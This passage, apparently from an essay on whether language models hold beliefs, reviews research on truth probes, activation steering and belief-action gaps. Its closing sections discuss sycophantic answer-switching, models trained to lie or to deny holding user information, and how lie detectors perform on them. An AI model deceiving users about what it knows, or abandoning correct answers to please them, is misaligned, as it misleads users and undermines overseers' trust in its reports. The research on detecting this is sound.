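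To study this question, Smolin and Wilder had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and give five probability estimates after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case depended on which passage it had just written. In a related test, answers that followed the same passage generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different passages. Answers that followed different passages usually still predicted one another somewhat, presumably because they came from the same network.

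This doesn't prove that each conversation is a separate believer. A person who thought about a patient on five different mornings might also reach five different estimates, and we would say that one person had changed her mind. But she can take account of her earlier thoughts, while the model's five lines of reasoning run in parallel, so none can be used to correct another.

In his 1987 notes, McCarthy pointed out that one computer can run many programs at once, and that one program can carry out the instructions of another. He thought that different purposes require different ways of separating the programs from the machine, and that some future systems may need distinctions nobody has yet thought of.

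Interpretationists can take the same approach and ascribe each belief to the thing whose behaviour it helps to predict. It makes sense to ascribe the belief that Paris is the capital of France to the network, because it predicts answers in almost every conversation, and the belief that Ava's tomato is wax to her conversation, because it predicts answers only there. But then the advice Ava gets depends on some beliefs that belong to the network and others that belong to the conversation. Someone who thinks that a belief must combine with others in a single mind will want to know what brings these beliefs together.

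## Looking for beliefs inside language models

An interpretationist can credit a language model with beliefs without looking inside it. But looking inside a model is easier than looking inside a brain. Researchers can record every number a network computes as it reads a sentence, change any of those numbers, and rerun the sentence as often as they like. If some state in the network works as a belief, they are more likely to find it than a neuroscientist is to find one of Nadia's beliefs in her brain.

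### How a probe works

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, in a sentence into a long list of numbers, then revises the lists in a series of steps called layers. Each list takes in information from earlier words, so the list for the last word can reflect the whole sentence. A probe is a small separate program that predicts something about the sentence from one of these lists alone.

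To look for beliefs, researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, and train the probe to tell them apart. Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomatoes are red | 2.0 | 1.0 | True |
| Lemons are yellow | 1.5 | 3.1 | True |
| Ripe tomatoes are blue | −1.8 | 0.9 | False |
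| Lemons are purple | −1.4 | 2.9 | False |

The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. If a and b are the two numbers, then

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁a + w₂b)).

The weights start out arbitrary. Training adjusts them gradually to move the probability towards 1 for the true statements and towards 0 for the false ones. The second number only separates tomatoes from lemons, so w₂ ends up close to 0. If w₁ is 2 after training, the probe gives "Ripe tomatoes are red" a probability of 0.98 and "Lemons are purple" 0.06.

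Testing the probe requires statements that played no part in the training. If "Snow is white" produces a first number of 1, the probe correctly gives it a high value, 0.88. But if "Snow is not white" produces 0.9, the probe gives it 0.86, although it is false. The first number then probably tracks whether a thing and a colour usually go together, which matched the truth in training only because no statement contained "not".

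The television-camera argument would apply even to a probe that never made this mistake. Someone could train a probe on the camera's three voltages, and in white light it would pick out red things almost perfectly. The probe would do the same job as the engineer with the meter, and the camera would still have no beliefs. A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, though in a looser sense than Dretske's, since real probes make mistakes. It does not show whether the network uses that information.

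Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle. The uncle is systematically wrong, so the forecaster predicts the opposite and does well. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he would never buy shares based on them.

### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, suggested that a system that predicts words would register whether a statement is true because this helps it predict what comes next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to call this a misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets.

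Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and inventions. They trained a probe to tell true from false on five subjects, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each subject. At the layers that worked best, average accuracy was 71% for the model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. Accuracy was only 54% when the same kind of probe used activations from BERT, an older language model, so the probes on OPT and LLaMA2 weren't just picking out true-sounding words.

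Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added "not" to some of the statements. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but only 37% to 41% on their negations, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes, adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently made something like the mistake about snow.

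Training a probe on more varied statements can help with negation, but it can't remove every such coincidence. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected what is widely believed would do just as well on them. It would be least helpful on disputed questions, where we most want to know what a model believes.

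Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their probe compared pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If it gave them probabilities p and q, its training minimised

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. Firm and consistent beliefs would make both terms zero, but so would a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Burns and colleagues adjusted the lists of numbers to hide which sentence contained the negation. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, the probes usually still detected the negation, and their accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones was between 50% and 57%.

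### Newer probes

More recent studies usually score probes by AUROC, the two-category version of the concordance score that Smolin and Wilder used. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements above true ones scores 0.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The simplest statements they used were sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes at layers 4 to 10 classified these almost perfectly but scored close to 0 on negated versions. In the middle layers this reversal disappeared, and probes trained on the simple statements also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and". This shows that probes needn't fail when a sentence contains "not", though it doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result,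 which came from the last few layers of an older model.

The same probes did badly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on a two-city version scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while probes trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The model therefore had some information about whether the longer statements were true, but in a form that the other probes couldn't detect. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

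A believer might not do better here. Few people have any opinion on whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 until they have worked it out, and the models could not write down any steps. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose probes with more than two categories. This seems sensible, because a probe limited to "true" and "false" will assign one of them even if the model has no belief about the statement.

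*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers collected statements about definitions, the world, logic, fiction and ethics, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on what the researchers call sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed to be an expert and favoured a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched its answer. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the sycophantic lies, did well on every one.

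A probe's high scores on new subjects don't establish what it detects. In *Rift* (2026), a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on lies about geography, then separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But each subject had only 12 facts, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers.

### Four conditions for a belief

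Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. Each is a matter of degree. The table applies them to the television camera's colour signal.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the camera's signal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the system should know | Yes, in white light |
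| Coherence | Related statements get consistent values, however someone words them | Only trivially |
| Uniformity | The same code works for different subjects | Only for the colours of different things |
| Use | The system relies on the state, in the way it would rely on a belief, to decide what to output | No |

The camera's signal for pure red never conflicts with itself, but this is because an engineer works out that red things aren't green. The camera can't represent "the tomato is red and the lamp is white" as a single claim. It uses the same code for tomatoes, buses and ties, but the code covers only colour. The camera also doesn't use the signal to decide anything.

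Beliefs can be false, so Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on fairly obvious questions. Someone interpreting an unknown language would likewise start by assuming that its speakers know whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein don't separately require that a state can be wrong, because anything that marks statements as true or false can mark them wrongly.

Uniformity is the most doubtful of the four. Herrmann and Levinstein say they include it partly because we could hardly measure a model's beliefs if each subject needed its own code. They accept that a model without a uniform code might still have beliefs in some sense. That must be right, since nobody doubts that Nadia has beliefs about both cities and tomatoes, even though we don't know whether her brain marks truths about them in the same way. The difficulties that Poulis and colleagues had with counting are therefore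 stronger evidence against a single, easily readable truth signal than against belief.

### Changing the state

Researchers test whether a model uses a state by changing it and seeing what happens. In the invented example, an experimenter could subtract 4 from the first number when the model processes "Ripe tomatoes are red", changing it from 2.0 to −2.0, and then run the later layers on the result. More generally, if h is the list of numbers and d is the direction that separates true statements from false ones, she replaces h with h + αd, where α sets the size and sign of the change.

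If the first number works as a belief, the model should now deny that ripe tomatoes are red and stop recommending red ones for tonight's salad, while its answers about snow should stay the same. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a similar test with a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers make the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it might recommend a newspaper instead.

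Such experiments need controls, because a large enough push in any direction could disrupt a network. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measured the average difference between a model's internal activity when it agrees with a request and when it disagrees. A push of three times this difference reversed the replies of three models, and a push half as large had an intermediate effect. A push as large as the full one, but in a random direction, changed almost nothing. The full push also didn't change the replies when the wording of the request gave the model's own judgement no role. However, removing the signal completely had no effect. This may be because the models store the same information in several places, or because such a large push puts a model into a state that it never reaches by itself.

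Some signals that probes detect easily have little influence on a model's answers. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along various truth directions and asked it 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, but the general direction, which worked for every kind of statement, lowered them by about 7%. They suggest that the general direction may be a mixture that a probe can detect but the model doesn't use.

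The effect of a push can also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports a push that made a model more likely to answer yes in simple contexts. On a set of questions about chakras, the same push had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after a long conversation about chakras. So an intervention that works as intended in one setting may not show what the same signal does in another.

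### Is the capital of France New York?

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing belief. They asked models factual questions and added false claims attributed to different sources, for example that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York. The models reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer.

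To see which answer was dominant inside the model, the researchers copied its internal state at each step into a second run of the same model. The second run was completing the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and the copied state replaced the one for "x". If the second run then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present. They calculated how often this happened across all layers and steps, then subtracted the figure for New York. The table gives the median result over many such questions. A positive number means the true answer dominated.

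| What the prompt added | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| An irrelevant remark ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an order to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Most of this is what we would expect of a belief. The irrelevant remark made little difference, and the encyclopedia made more difference than the Reddit post. The researchers then strengthened one of the two answers inside the model while it was reasoning. The final answer was the intended one in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

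In the last row of the table, however, an order to defer to the user shifted the balance further than the encyclopedia did, even though such an order is hardly evidence about France. This is a problem because it suggests that the measure partly reflects the response the model is preparing. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues allow for this, because they use "belief" for whatever guides the response, whether or not the model takes it to be true.

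For the same reason, the intervention can't rule out that strengthening "New York" just made those words easier to produce. A better test would be to strengthen "New York" and then ask the model which river flows through the capital of France. If the model had come to believe that the capital was New York, it should name the Hudson. If it had only become more likely to produce the words "New York", it should still name the Seine.

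### Information that doesn't reach the action

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move around a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, a probe detected with 100% accuracy whether the model had the key, even in situations that weren't in the probe's training data. Another probe located the model to within one step of its true position 95.5% of the time.

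The model often failed to act on this information. In three examples that Okcu and colleagues describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. When the model reasoned before moving, its moves fit the information better, even though its position was then harder to read with the probes.

People also push doors that they know they should pull, so an occasional lapse doesn't show that a belief is missing. The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice of move usually changed to match. Editing its internal states had much less effect. In a model like this, the text it has just written may partly serve as a belief, as a notebook might for someone with a bad memory. If so, researchers who probe the network at a single moment may be looking in the wrong place.

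### When a false answer is a lie

Suppose a model tells Ava that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model believes this, it needs better information about mushrooms. If it believes the mushroom is poisonous, better information won't help, and its developers have a much more serious problem, because the model is saying something it believes is false.

Developers therefore want a detector that can reveal deception from a model's internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody can yet test one properly. A test needs examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive, and the right label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

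They give several reasons why it is hard to label a model's answers as lies. Developers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model might be trying to mislead her, or it might have acquired something more like a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead. A model that follows an instruction to play a liar may only be acting. A prompt that seems to make a model lie may instead have changed what the model believes.

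The sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues collected illustrate the last difficulty. The researchers treated the model's first answer as its true belief, and its switch to the user's answer as a lie. But if someone with a doctorate in mathematics tells you that your answer is wrong, you may honestly change your mind. The probe trained on all the data could tell the switched answers from the others, so something inside the model was different, but that difference could have been a sign of deference rather than dishonesty.

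Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out a circularity in testing lie detectors. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to show that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue.

They dealt with this as well as they could by training 13 models to conceal something while revealing it in their written reasoning. Some of these models had information about the user's gender, used it when relevant to a request, and denied having it when the user asked. The researchers also checked that the models used the hidden information in new tasks that didn't mention it. This is good evidence of belief by the standard of use, because the information guided what the models did even though they denied having it.

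Cooney and colleagues then tried four lie detectors. Three of them, including two probes, didn't use the models' written reasoning. When a prompt told a model to lie, their median accuracies were between 0.81 and 0.85, where guessing would score 0.5. On models that had learned to lie in training, they fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The fourth detector, which used the reasoning, still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the same kind of reasoning to establish what the models believed.
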